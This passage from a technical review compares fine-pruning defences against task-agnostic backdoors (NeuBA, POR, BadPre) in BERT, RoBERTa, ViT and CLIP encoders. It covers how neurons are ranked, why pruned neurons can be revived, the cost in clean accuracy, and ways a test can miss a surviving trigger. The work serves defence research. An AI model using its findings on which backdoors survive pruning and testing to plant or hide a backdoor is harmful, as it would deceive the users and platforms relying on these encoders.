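The neuron's term in the block's sum is therefore also zero. This would not work with an activation function such as a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at an input of zero, because the neuron would then add half its outgoing vector to the sum for every text.

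Zeroing the 768 incoming weights and the bias leaves the 768 outgoing weights with nothing to multiply, so all 1,537 of the neuron's parameters become idle. For the largest number of neurons that Zhu and colleagues pruned, the total is

24,576 × 1,537 = 37,773,312

or about 37.8 million parameters, roughly a third of BERT-base. The encoder file stays the same size, since about half of these parameters are now zeros and the other half keep their old values.

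The deletion is not necessarily permanent. Let u be the neuron's outgoing vector and g the gradient of the loss at the block's output. During fine-tuning, the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is

GELU′(0) × (u·g) × x = 0.5 × (u·g) × x

If pruning sets a neuron's incoming weights and bias to zero but keeps its outgoing weights, the gradient on the incoming weights is generally not zero under GELU, so fine-tuning can reactivate the neuron. Under ReLU the neuron would normally stay inactive, because common software sets ReLU's slope at zero to zero. Fine-tuning on clean text doesn't train a reactivated neuron to respond to the trigger again, but the neuron still adds a multiple of the attacker's outgoing vector to the layer's output.

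Zeroing only the outgoing weights has the opposite weakness, since the neuron still activates on the trigger and fine-tuning can give it a new output. If the defender zeroes both sets of weights and the bias, the activation and u are both zero, so all the neuron's gradients are zero and it stays dead. A user could also keep the neuron dead by holding the pruned weights at zero throughout fine-tuning, but a platform cannot make its users do this, so it would do better to zero both sets of weights and the bias.

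Because GELU's outputs can be negative, the signed average in step 2 can also miss a backdoor neuron. Suppose 80% of an encoder's neurons average below zero. A backdoor neuron that clean text switches off completely averages almost zero, so it would rank near the top of that 80%. Deleting the lowest two-thirds of all neurons would then leave it in place. Ranking by average absolute activation would avoid this. Liu and colleagues did not have to choose between signed and absolute averages, because ReLU never outputs negative numbers.

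### Pruning a classifier that a user has already fine-tuned

Zhang and colleagues tested a form of fine-pruning that a user of the encoder could apply. They fine-tuned the NeuBA encoder on a task, recorded activations in the resulting classifier, pruned the least active units and fine-tuned again. For each task, they searched pruning ratios from 10% to 60% for one that would make the classifier resist the attack and preserve its performance on clean inputs.

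On SST-2, the ASR fell from 100.0% to 8.7% for the positive label and from 93.0% to 12.5% for the negative label. The pruned classifier's accuracy was 92.0%, and a model with that accuracy but no backdoor would still have an ASR of about 8% or more on its worse label, so little of the attack was left.

On OLID, the ASR for "offensive" fell to 9.3%, but for "not offensive" it fell only from 91.9% to 44.6%. The 44.6% overstates how much of the backdoor remained, because the classifier misses many offensive posts even without a backdoor. Softmax Attack, which plants none, reached 30.4% on the same label, about 14 percentage points lower.

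In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues pruned outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, not the 3,072 neurons in the middle of each feed-forward part. Each part outputs 768 numbers, so the 24 parts of BERT-base have 18,432 outputs in total. Deleting one output of a feed-forward part removes one entry from the outgoing vector of each of its 3,072 neurons and leaves the other 767 in place. The block also adds its input back to the result, so whatever earlier blocks added to that entry still passes through.

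The experiment is therefore good evidence that a user can weaken NeuBA by pruning and retraining, but it does not show that dormant feed-forward neurons carried the backdoor.

### Pruning the encoder before anyone fine-tunes it

Zhu and colleagues took the platform's position. They pruned the encoders that the three teams of attackers had released, using only passages from books, and then fine-tuned each one for three passes over the task's data. They tried three amounts of pruning:

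- **Last block only:** all 3,072 feed-forward neurons of block 12, following the original practice of pruning the last layer.
- **Moderate:** 12,288 neurons from all blocks, a third of the total.
- **Aggressive:** 18,432 neurons for POR and BadPre and 24,576 for NeuBA, which is half and two-thirds of the total, with no attempt to protect accuracy.

The table gives the maximum ASR on SST-2 in per cent:

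| Attack | No pruning | Last block only | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 100 | 100 | 98.03 | 63.60 |
| BadPre | 99.34 | 22.00 | 49.61 | 19.58 |
| NeuBA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65.90 |

A clean model as accurate as these pruned encoders would have a maximum ASR of at least 8% to 11%. Pruning brought BadPre's maximum ASR fairly close to that level but left working triggers in both encoders with target vectors.

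The last-block result is the easiest to interpret, because deleting every feed-forward neuron in the block makes the ranking irrelevant. For POR and NeuBA, at least one trigger still worked perfectly. The average ASR also stayed high, at 98.73% for POR and 93.0% for NeuBA, so most triggers worked without those neurons. Zhang and colleagues had inferred from resetting the pooler that BERT stores NeuBA mainly in its top layers. If so, the feed-forward neurons of the last block are not essential to storing it.

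On SST-2, by contrast, deleting 3,072 neurons from the last block weakened BadPre more than deleting 12,288 across the encoder, so the location of the neurons mattered more than their number. The attack may pass through the last feed-forward part, enough of which survived the pruning across the encoder. But this cannot fully explain the results, because the same last-block pruning left a maximum ASR of 83.32% on the hate-speech task HSOL. BadPre has no target vector, and the effect of its corrupted output may depend heavily on the classifier that each task produces.

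The aggressive version did weaken POR and NeuBA, and their average ASRs fell further than their maxima, to 32.50% and 41.88%. Some triggers had nearly stopped working, while others had not. By then, accuracy on SST-2 had fallen by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points across the three encoders, so pruning BERT did not reproduce the sequence that Liu and colleagues saw, in which the attack fails before accuracy drops.

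Other encoders gave mixed results. In RoBERTa with NeuBA, the maximum ASR on SST-2 was still 100% after moderate pruning and 73.46% after deleting 24,576 neurons. Aggressive pruning of a vision transformer left the maximum between 58.33% and 100% on four image tasks. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the maximum ranged from 7.10% to 28.32% on the same tasks.

For POR and NeuBA on SST-2, deleting the most dormant half to two-thirds of the feed-forward neurons was not enough to reach the clean error level. We can infer little from this about how concentrated these backdoors are. They may involve a few neurons that the ranking missed, perhaps because those neurons are useful on clean text or because of the problem with signed averages. They may also rely on attention, which this pruning does not change.

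Zhu and colleagues argue that the neurons with the smallest clean activations may not be those related to the backdoor. If deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons also lowered POR's maximum to about 64%, ranking neurons by clean activation would have contributed nothing.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Both teams worked on NeuBA in BERT, and Zhu and colleagues used the encoder that Zhang and colleagues had released, so a difference in the backdoor itself is unlikely to explain the gap. Almost everything else differed:

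| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the ranking | The task's own data | Passages from books |
| Units | Outputs of attention and feed-forward parts | Feed-forward neurons |
| Order of work | Fine-tune, prune, fine-tune again | Prune, then fine-tune |
| Amount pruned | Best ratio from 10% to 60% for each task | Fixed numbers |
| Figure reported | Best ASR for each label | Maximum over triggers and labels |
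| NeuBA on SST-2 after pruning | 8.7% and 12.5% | 65.90% at best |

Classifying film reviews uses only part of what BERT can do. A neuron that fires on some passages of fiction but never matters for reviews looks dormant on the user's data and active on the platform's. If the backdoor shares that neuron, only the user's ranking will put it near the bottom. The user can also do without the neuron, because the classifier has a single task.

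Pruning attention outputs can interrupt a signal on its way from the trigger to [CLS]. Pruning feed-forward neurons affects that route only indirectly, by changing the inputs to attention. This difference could matter a great deal if attention carries much of the backdoor, as studies of task-specific backdoors suggest.

The two experiments trained their classifiers at different times. In the user's experiment, the model went through five passes of fine-tuning before pruning and more afterwards. The classifier had learned to separate clean reviews before the damage, so the second round only had to repair it. In the platform's experiment, a new classifier with random weights learned from an encoder that was already damaged. The extra training alone does not explain the difference in results, since the first round left the attack almost intact, but it may be more effective on a backdoor that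 pruning has already weakened.

Zhang and colleagues fed each trigger to the classifier on its own, took the resulting label as the trigger's target, and reported the best ASR for each label. Zhu and colleagues' maximum ASR covers every label, so it can detect a trigger that produces one label on its own and a different one inside a sentence. But this difference probably explains little of the gap, because the higher of the user's two figures is only 12.5%.

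The user's figures come from a search over pruning ratios that used the ASR, which favours low numbers, while the platform's come from fixed amounts of pruning.

Neither team varied these factors separately, so the effect of each is unknown. A useful next experiment would be to prune the same 24,576 feed-forward neurons in both settings, once with reviews and once with books. If the reviews gave a much lower ASR, the platform's main disadvantage would be its data.

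### More recent tests

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, planted their own NeuBA and POR backdoors in BERT, with six triggers for each and two schemes for POR's target vectors. They then compared several repairs, including fine-pruning, and averaged the results over five runs. The ASRs on SST-2 were:

| Attack | Before fine-pruning (%) | After fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 75.92 | 14.64 |
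| POR, first scheme | 100.00 | 47.97 |
| POR, second scheme | 99.55 | 59.94 |

Clean BERT had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.02% in the same test. Fine-pruning therefore removed most of NeuBA's effect but left about half of POR's. On OLID, POR's ASR was still above 98% after fine-pruning.

The POR attack survives in a weakened form, as the attack did in the platform experiment. The NeuBA result is closer to what Zhang and colleagues found, but this NeuBA backdoor was weaker to begin with, so pruning had less to remove. Zhao and colleagues searched for triggers in 15 pretrained models, including newer encoders such as DeBERTa, but they made this comparison of repairs on BERT. There still seems to be no published test of feed-forward pruning against task-agnostic backdoors in a text encoder newer than RoBERTa.

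*CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in transformers for tabular data, found that deleting up to 90% of the feed-forward neurons and then fine-tuning for five epochs mostly failed to remove the attack.

### Choosing how many neurons to delete

A search guided by the ASR needs the trigger, which a real defender usually lacks, and a defender who had it could rank neurons by paired difference instead of dormancy. The search by Zhang and colleagues is a reasonable way to find out what pruning can achieve, but its result is the best case for a defender who happens to guess the right ratio. The fixed numbers in the platform experiment have a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues deleted 24,576 neurons from the NeuBA encoder and 18,432 from the other two, but a platform that does not know which attack it faces has no basis for choosing different numbers.

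A budget for clean accuracy requires no knowledge of the trigger or the attack. If A(r) is the clean accuracy after pruning a share r of the neurons, and b is the largest acceptable loss, the defender chooses

r* = the largest r for which A(r) ≥ A(0) − b

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a rule for choosing the pruning ratio in its fine-pruning baseline. The rule tries ratios from 10% to 95% and picks the largest that keeps performance on clean images and text within 2.5% of its baseline level. The pruned part is then fine-tuned on 1,000 clean samples. A defender can follow every step without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

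In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) applied an accuracy threshold to BERT, although they pruned attention heads and the backdoors were specific to one task. One of their methods first fine-tunes the suspect model and scores each head by the size of the loss gradient for some of its weights. It removes the lowest-scoring heads a few at a time until validation accuracy falls below 85%, then undoes the last removal. Finally, it removes the same heads from the original suspect model and fine-tunes the result.

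One test used an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. After plain fine-tuning, the model still misclassified 41.73% of negative reviews with this structure as positive, and pruning reduced this to 31.71%. Final accuracy was 91.61%, above the 85% threshold, because the last round of fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy lost to pruning. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning reduced the misclassification rate to 33.35%, and results varied enough between runs that the difference between the two methods may be noise.

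The final accuracy in that test shows that the timing of the A(r) measurement matters. If the defender applies a limit on accuracy loss straight after pruning, the measured loss includes damage that fine-tuning would repair, so a tight limit ends pruning early. The defender could instead fine-tune at every candidate ratio and measure accuracy afterwards. This takes longer, but fine-tuning BERT is quick enough that a user could test six or ten ratios.

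The defender must also choose the size of the budget, and that choice can depend on knowing the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues took their 85% threshold from earlier work, but their argument that it is the best one rests on a plot of accuracy against attack success, which a defender could not draw without the trigger.

An accuracy budget also does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone, because clean accuracy does not show how much pruning is needed to remove it. In Liu and colleagues' face recogniser, the attack happened to fail before pruning reached the budget. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), a study of backdoors in vision transformers, the budget stopped pruning after 3.49% of the feed-forward neurons had been removed, and the attack survived.

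The choice of budget can make a large difference, as the results for NeuBA in BERT on SST-2 show. A budget of two percentage points after fine-tuning would have allowed deleting 12,288 neurons but not 24,576, and the maximum ASR with 12,288 deleted was still 100%. A budget of four points would have allowed deleting 24,576, which lowered the maximum ASR to 65.90%.

A platform cannot compute even this much for its users' tasks. It could measure the masked-word loss on held-out text, or fine-tune the pruned encoder on a few public datasets and apply a budget to the worst result. Either check would catch severe damage but might miss the loss of a neuron that matters for an untested task.

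## What pruning costs in clean accuracy

Deleting half to two-thirds of a text encoder's feed-forward neurons lowers accuracy by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points on film reviews, and by less than 1.5 points on news items and hate speech. These losses are small for so much deletion, but the tasks are fairly easy, and fine-tuning after pruning may have repaired some of the damage. Image encoders often lose more accuracy, as do text encoders on harder tasks.

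### Text encoders with a backdoor

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on clean text after pruning each encoder with passages from books and fine-tuning it on the task:

| Encoder | Feed-forward neurons pruned | SST-2 (%) | HSOL (%) | AG News (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with POR | None | 91.87 | 95.63 | 91.16 |
| BERT with POR | One third | 90.44 | 95.59 | 90.57 |
| BERT with POR | Half | 90.17 | 95.51 | 90.46 |
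| BERT with BadPre | None | 91.54 | 95.51 | 91.20 |
| BERT with BadPre | One third | 89.40 | 94.99 | 90.50 |
| BERT with BadPre | Half | 89.02 | 95.39 | 90.42 |
| BERT with NeuBA | None | 92.20 | 95.51 | 91.59 |
| BERT with NeuBA | One third | 90.77 | 95.55 | 90.99 |
| BERT with NeuBA | Two-thirds | 88.91 | 95.43 | 90.12 |
| RoBERTa with NeuBA | None | 94.73 | 95.07 | 91.30 |
| RoBERTa with NeuBA | One third | 92.42 | 95.11 | 90.71 |
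| RoBERTa with NeuBA | Two-thirds | 89.73 | 95.43 | 89.91 |

The heaviest pruning lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 1.70 points for POR, 2.52 for BadPre, 3.29 for NeuBA in BERT and 5.00 for NeuBA in RoBERTa. Accuracy on AG News fell by 0.70 to 1.47 points. On HSOL, the hate-speech task, it fell by about 0.1 points in the three BERT encoders and rose by 0.36 in RoBERTa.

Accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the number of neurons deleted. In the POR encoder, deleting the first 12,288 neurons lowered SST-2 accuracy by 1.43 points, and deleting the next 6,144 lowered it by only 0.27 more. In BERT with NeuBA, deleting the first third of the neurons also lowered accuracy by 1.43 points, but deleting the second third lowered it by another 1.86. RoBERTa lost the most accuracy. After two-thirds of its neurons were deleted, it was less accurate on SST-2 than an unpruned, clean BERT (91.82%), so a user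 who had chosen RoBERTa for its accuracy would have done better with BERT.

Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so the POR encoder's loss of 1.70 points amounts to 31 sentences. Accuracy also varies with the random seed. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their unpruned NeuBA encoder with five seeds, its SST-2 accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the difference between two single runs. Zhu and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds for their results. A loss of 3.29 points is too large to attribute to the seed, but RoBERTa's gain on HSOL is not evidence that pruning helps.

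Whether pruning looks acceptable can depend on the test task. Under a 2.5% limit on lost performance, like the one in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, all four encoders would pass at their heaviest pruning after fine-tuning on AG News or HSOL, but only the POR encoder would pass after fine-tuning on SST-2.

Pruning a finished classifier with task data reduces clean performance by a similar amount. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 93.2% to 92.0%. The F1 score fell from 80.7 to 80.0 on OLID and from 98.7 to 98.6 on the spam task Enron. They don't report which pruning ratio they chose for each task, so the share of units pruned for the 1.2-point loss on SST-2 is unknown. The two teams' accuracies aren't comparable, because Zhang and colleagues trained for five passes instead of three, and their unpruned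 NeuBA classifier was already a point more accurate.

### Encoders that never had a backdoor

A platform also has to consider what pruning does to clean encoders. Zhu and colleagues deleted a third of the feed-forward neurons (12,288) from clean BERT and clean RoBERTa:

| Clean encoder | SST-2 (%) | HSOL (%) | AG News (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unpruned | 91.82 | 95.35 | 91.96 |
| BERT, one third pruned | 91.05 | 95.07 | 90.86 |
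| RoBERTa, unpruned | 94.73 | 95.23 | 90.82 |
| RoBERTa, one third pruned | 92.97 | 95.15 | 90.54 |

BERT's loss of 0.77 points on SST-2 amounts to only 14 sentences and could be partly due to chance. RoBERTa's loss of 1.76 points is harder to dismiss, because it raises the number of errors in 10,000 reviews by a third, from 527 to 703.

The platform cannot avoid this cost by pruning only the bad encoders unless it knows which ones they are, and clean accuracy doesn't reveal them. It must therefore prune every encoder or none. If 10 encoders in 1,000 had a backdoor, the users of the other 990 would lose accuracy and gain no protection. In symbols, if a share p of encoders have a backdoor, the average loss per encoder is

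(1 − p) × (loss for a clean encoder) + p × (loss for a backdoored encoder)

When p is small, nearly all of this comes from the first term, so the loss for clean encoders should count most in the decision.

These figures probably understate how much clean accuracy would drop if enough neurons were pruned to defend against these attacks. After a third of the neurons were deleted, both POR and NeuBA still had a trigger that worked almost perfectly on SST-2. Heavier pruning weakened those attacks, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how it affects a clean encoder's accuracy.

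It's also unclear whether a backdoor makes an encoder lose more accuracy when pruned. With one third of the neurons pruned, clean BERT lost less accuracy on SST-2 than the three backdoored versions, which lost between 1.43 and 2.14 points. On AG News it lost more, 1.10 points compared with 0.59 to 0.70.

### Image encoders

Zhu and colleagues also pruned a vision transformer (ViT) with the NeuBA backdoor and a version of CLIP whose image encoder they had poisoned in a similar way. The tasks were to separate recyclable from organic waste, cats from dogs, two kinds of traffic sign, and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The table gives the results of their heaviest pruning:

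| Task | ViT accuracy (%) | ViT maximum ASR after pruning (%) | CLIP accuracy (%) | CLIP maximum ASR after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | 93.71 → 91.68 | 99.14 | 94.11 → 92.40 | 16.91 |
| Cats and dogs | 95.76 → 89.48 | 100 | 97.92 → 93.96 | 28.32 |
| Traffic signs | 99.79 → 99.29 | 58.33 | 99.93 → 97.45 | 7.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.58 → 89.51 | 74.93 | 96.07 → 92.67 | 11.24 |

On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered ViT's clean accuracy by 6.07 points, yet the most effective trigger still worked on about three-quarters of images. CLIP lost 3.40 points, and its maximum attack success rate (ASR) fell to 11.24%. Losing more accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee more protection. Pruning may not have fully repaired CLIP either, since the method that Zhu and colleagues propose instead lowered the maximum ASR to 3.76% with almost the same accuracy.

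The comparison can't show that CLIP's design makes it easier to repair. The two backdoors came from different sources, and Zhu and colleagues ranked ViT's neurons with 50,000 images from ImageNet and CLIP's with 10,000 from COCO, another photo collection. They also don't report how many neurons they deleted from either model, so ViT may have lost more accuracy because they deleted more of its neurons.

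The number of classes doesn't explain the losses, because ViT lost slightly more on cats and dogs than on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on cats and dogs also fell for VGGNet, a convolutional network, by 7.76 points in the platform experiment and by 5.1 points (from 96.1% to 91.0%) when Zhang and colleagues pruned a finished classifier with task data. The losses they measured on waste and traffic signs were below one point.

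### Why so many neurons can go

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters outside the token vectors, according to *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025), but a given input uses only some of their neurons. The paper cites earlier work in which as few as 3–5% of feed-forward activations were nonzero. Different inputs activate different neurons, so a defender couldn't delete the other 95%, but a classifier for one narrow task may never need many of them.

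Random deletion shows how much slack there is. Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Structure Function Search*, pruned feed-forward neurons from the first, sixth and last blocks of a BERT-base classifier for AG News. They compared their own ranking with two rankings by weight size and with random choice, and then retrained only the final classifier layer:

| Neurons removed from the three blocks | Ranking | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
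|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.54 | – |
| 70% | Their own | 94.33 | 94.59 |
| 70% | Random | 94.17 | 94.39 |
| 90% | Their own | 94.00 | 94.25 |
| 90% | Random | 93.78 | 94.00 |

Deleting a random 90% of the neurons in these blocks, without any retraining, lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. The better rankings reduced that loss by only a few tenths of a point. High accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that a defender deleted the right neurons, since almost any choice would have kept accuracy high on this task. But 90% of three blocks is only about 8,300 neurons, or 22.5% of those in BERT-base. Even the smaller amount that Zhu and colleagues pruned across the whole encoder was larger than this. The nine untouched blocks may have compensated for the damage.

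The location of the deleted neurons also seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues deleted all 3,072 feed-forward neurons in the last block, accuracy changed by at most half a point for all four backdoored text encoders on all three tasks. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason. Language models pretrained with their feed-forward parts concentrated in the middle 70% of layers tended to outperform the standard design, which suggests that the parts in the first and last few layers may be redundant.

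A short argument from Illeperuma and colleagues explains why a damaged encoder can still give the right answers. A linear classifier chooses the label with the highest score. Let γ be the gap between the top two scores for some text, ε the distance that pruning moves the vector entering the classifier, and B the length of the longest row in the classifier's weight matrix. Each score changes by at most Bε, so the gap shrinks by at most 2Bε. The label therefore cannot change if

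ε < γ / (2B)

With a gap of 4 and B = 1, for example, the vector can move by almost 2 in any direction without changing the answer. Pruning changes the answers on texts with narrow gaps first, so a task with few such texts will seem almost unaffected. The inequality also applies to triggered text, so if a target vector gives the attacker's label a wide lead, pruning can move the vector considerably without changing the attack success rate (ASR).

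An encoder trained with fewer neurons from the start may be just as accurate as a full-sized one. *Parameter Reduction Improves Vision Transformers* (2025) compares a standard ViT with two versions that have 67.3% of its parameters, one with narrower feed-forward parts and one whose neighbouring blocks share feed-forward parts. Both were slightly more accurate than the standard ViT on ImageNet. Unlike these smaller networks, which learned to work without the extra capacity, a pruned encoder loses neurons it had already learned to use. That may be why ViT lost six points in the other experiment.

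### Where cheap pruning stops

SST-2, AG News and HSOL ask for a rough judgement about a whole text, and a few telling words often give it away. Judging grammar or finding the answer to a question depends more on details. Lim, Lee and Choi (2025), in *PGB*, pruned attention and feed-forward weights from BERT-base classifiers and then fine-tuned them again. The percentages in the headings are shares of 85 million parameters:

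| Task | Unpruned | 50% pruned | 88% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, duplicate questions (accuracy) | 91.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| SST-2, film reviews (accuracy) | 93.2 | 92.3 | 89.6 |
| QNLI, whether a passage answers a question (accuracy) | 91.4 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| MRPC, paraphrases (accuracy) | 86.3 | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1, finding answers in a passage (F1) | 88.3 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| RTE, whether one text follows from another (accuracy) | 66.8 | 64.6 | 54.3 |
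| CoLA, grammatical sentences (Matthews correlation × 100) | 58.9 | 54.9 | 39.5 |

With 50% pruned, most tasks lost about two points or less. With 88% pruned, duplicate-question detection lost only 1.4 points, but RTE, which has two labels, was close to guessing, and the Matthews correlation on CoLA (100 for perfect predictions, about zero for guessing) fell by a third. Testing only on duplicate questions would have missed this damage.

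This is close to the best a platform could expect, because Lim and colleagues used data from each task to estimate how much each weight mattered, then adjusted the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones before fine-tuning. Ranking by average activation on novels uses no task data and doesn't adjust the surviving weights.

Removing whole units also hurt a grammar task most. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, deleted about 40% of BERT-base's feed-forward neurons and attention heads, then retrained briefly. Accuracy fell from 87.39% to 85.89% on SST-2 and rose slightly on QNLI, but the Matthews correlation on CoLA, the grammar task, dropped from 0.559 to 0.396. Wang had fine-tuned the original model for only one pass, and it scored 63.70% on MNLI, where BERT normally reaches about 84%. The small gains may therefore reflect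 the extra training after pruning.

How much of a model can be pruned before its accuracy drops sharply depends on the model as well as the task. In the same study, TinyLlama, a text generator with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 87.84% on SST-2 with 42% of its prunable units removed and 87.73% with 61% removed. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 88.76% to 82.34% between the same two levels, so a defender can't assume that a pruning ratio that is safe for one encoder is safe for another.

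Experiments outside language models also link accuracy loss from pruning to task difficulty. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), accuracy fell much faster on a hard task than on an easy one as the smallest weights were removed. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) is closer to the platform's situation because it removes the smallest pretrained weights, keeps them at zero and then fine-tunes. It argues that this does lasting harm on difficult tasks, and it counts a task as harder when there are fewer training examples. If the same holds for whole neurons, users with small datasets would lose more accuracy than the SST-2 figures suggest, since SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences.

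### Rare classes, confidence and frozen encoders

Overall accuracy can hide serious damage to a small class. If 2% of inputs belong to a class and pruning lowers accuracy on that class from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues guard against this on OLID and Enron by using the macro F1 score, which gives every class the same weight. Zhu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, even for hate speech.

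Ranking neurons by average activation makes pruning more likely to reduce clean accuracy. A neuron that outputs 3.0 on 1% of texts and zero on the rest averages 0.03, so it looks dormant, but the texts that activate it may all belong to a class that depends on it. On clean text, it looks much like a neuron that responds only to a trigger, so the defender deletes both.

A classifier can also keep its accuracy but become over- or underconfident. This matters to a user who sends uncertain cases to a human moderator, for instance. Expected calibration error measures the problem by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence and averaging the mismatch:

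ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy of group g − average confidence of group g|

Here n_g is the number of predictions in group g and n is the total. In the AG News experiment by Illeperuma and colleagues, the error was 0.012 before pruning. It fell to 0.006 after they pruned a random 70% of the neurons in the three blocks, then rose to 0.018 when they retrained the final layer. Retraining probably caused the increase, rather than pruning, because the error was about 0.020 even when they pruned only 10% before retraining. The changes are small, but a user who looked only at accuracy would see no downside to retraining.

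Some users freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its vectors, or compare the vectors directly to search for similar texts. The accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report don't cover these uses, because they were all measured after full fine-tuning, which can repair a lot of damage. In *DF-LoGiT*, deleting only 644 feed-forward neurons from a vision transformer lowered its clean accuracy from 78.88% to 74.36%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 79.55%. A ranking by signed averages would have deleted neurons with a steady negative output first. Deleting them adds nearly the same vector to the block's output for every image. Fine-tuning can cancel this shift by adjusting a bias, but it would remain in a frozen encoder.

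Without retraining, BERT lost far less accuracy on AG News, but Illeperuma and colleagues had pruned a classifier already trained for that task. *Secure Transfer Learning* provides the closest evidence for a frozen encoder. In its image experiments, deleting the least trusted 10% of channels lowered accuracy by eight points. A platform could measure the loss for text directly by freezing the pruned and unpruned encoders, training a classifier on top of each with a few public datasets, and comparing their accuracy.

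## Checking a pruned encoder for a surviving backdoor

A pruned encoder can keep most of its accuracy, show a low attack success rate (ASR) in a test, and still carry a working backdoor. The tester may have used a task on which the trigger is weak, or averaged one strong trigger with several weak ones. Fine-tuning can also revive a backdoor that a repair had suppressed. A platform therefore has to test the encoder after fine-tuning, on several tasks, and report the ASR of each trigger separately.

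### Differences between tasks

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned each pruned encoder on three tasks. The maximum ASR often depended heavily on the task:

| Encoder | Feed-forward neurons pruned | SST-2 (%) | HSOL (%) | AG News (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with POR | One third (12,288) | 98.03 | 7.38 | 7.14 |
| BERT with BadPre | Last block (3,072) | 22.00 | 83.32 | 47.96 |
| BERT with NeuBA | Two-thirds (24,576) | 65.90 | 7.54 | 7.81 |
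| RoBERTa with NeuBA | Two-thirds (24,576) | 73.46 | 27.91 | 98.23 |

A platform that tested the pruned POR encoder only on hate speech (HSOL) and news would probably have published it, because a maximum ASR of 7% looks like a nearly complete repair. Clean classifiers of the same accuracy would have a maximum ASR of at least 4% on hate speech and at least 3% on news. But on film reviews, at least one trigger still worked almost every time.

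The attack was strongest on news in RoBERTa and on hate speech in the BadPre encoder, so film reviews are not always the best task for revealing a surviving backdoor.

The number of labels can't explain the POR result, because SST-2 and HSOL both have two. Text length doesn't explain it either, since one inserted word should matter most in a short text, but the HSOL posts are the shortest. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) gives average lengths of 13.2 for HSOL, 19.2 for SST-2 and 37.1 for AG News.

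A more likely explanation is that pruning leaves a weakened trigger, which moves the [CLS] vector only part of the way to its target. Call this movement Δ, and let w_y and w_c be the classifier's rows for the correct label y and another label c. The trigger changes the gap between the two scores by

(w_c − w_y)·Δ

The label flips from y to c if this change exceeds y's lead. Suppose the lead is 4, Δ has length 10 and w_c − w_y has length 1. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the change is 5 and the label flips. If the cosine is 0.1 for another task's classifier, the change is only 1 and the label stays the same. The same leftover movement can therefore flip the label on one task but not on another. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so Δ will differ somewhat between tasks too.

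### Averages and labels

With a third of its neurons pruned, the NeuBA encoder had an average ASR of 36.54% on hate speech and a maximum of 88.29%. The average covers six triggers, so the other five averaged

(6 × 36.54 − 88.29) ÷ 5 ≈ 26.2%

The average doesn't show how well the most effective trigger works, and that is the trigger an attacker would choose. RoBERTa's result on news is more extreme, with an average of 38.04% and a maximum of 98.23%.

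A small gap between the average and the maximum is harder to interpret. With half its neurons pruned, the BadPre encoder had an average of 18.81% on SST-2 and a maximum of 19.58%. All five triggers may still have had a similar weak effect. But a classifier with no backdoor that mislabels 19% of one class and 3% of the other would give nearly the same figures and the same 89% accuracy. Measuring how often the classifier makes the same mistakes without a trigger would show which explanation is right.

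The ASR also has to cover every label, because a repair can redirect a trigger to another label instead of disabling it. Chapagain and colleagues discuss this problem in defences that train a classifier to increase its loss on triggered examples. This training lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the scores of all the others, so the trigger may start producing a different wrong label. The repair would still pass a test that checks only the original label.

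Pruning doesn't discourage a particular label in this way, but the label a trigger produces can still change when a user trains a new classifier. Zhu and colleagues take the highest ASR over all labels, which covers both cases.

Even the highest ASR can understate the damage when a trigger scatters texts over several wrong labels. If the trigger made a four-label classifier pick labels at random, the ASR would be only about 25% for every label, but accuracy on triggered text would fall to 25%. A tester should therefore also report accuracy on triggered text.

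### How fine-tuning can bring a backdoor back

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu et al., NeurIPS 2024) measured the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning a repaired network. The experiments used image classifiers and assumed a defender who has 5% of the training data, clean and labelled.

Their way of finding backdoor neurons doesn't assume that these neurons are dormant. The defender copies the network and trains the copy to do badly on clean images, by increasing its loss until accuracy drops to 10% or below. This is called clean unlearning. Each neuron's score is its total change in weight:

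NWC(k) = Σ |θᵢ′ − θᵢ|, with the sum over the weights i of neuron k

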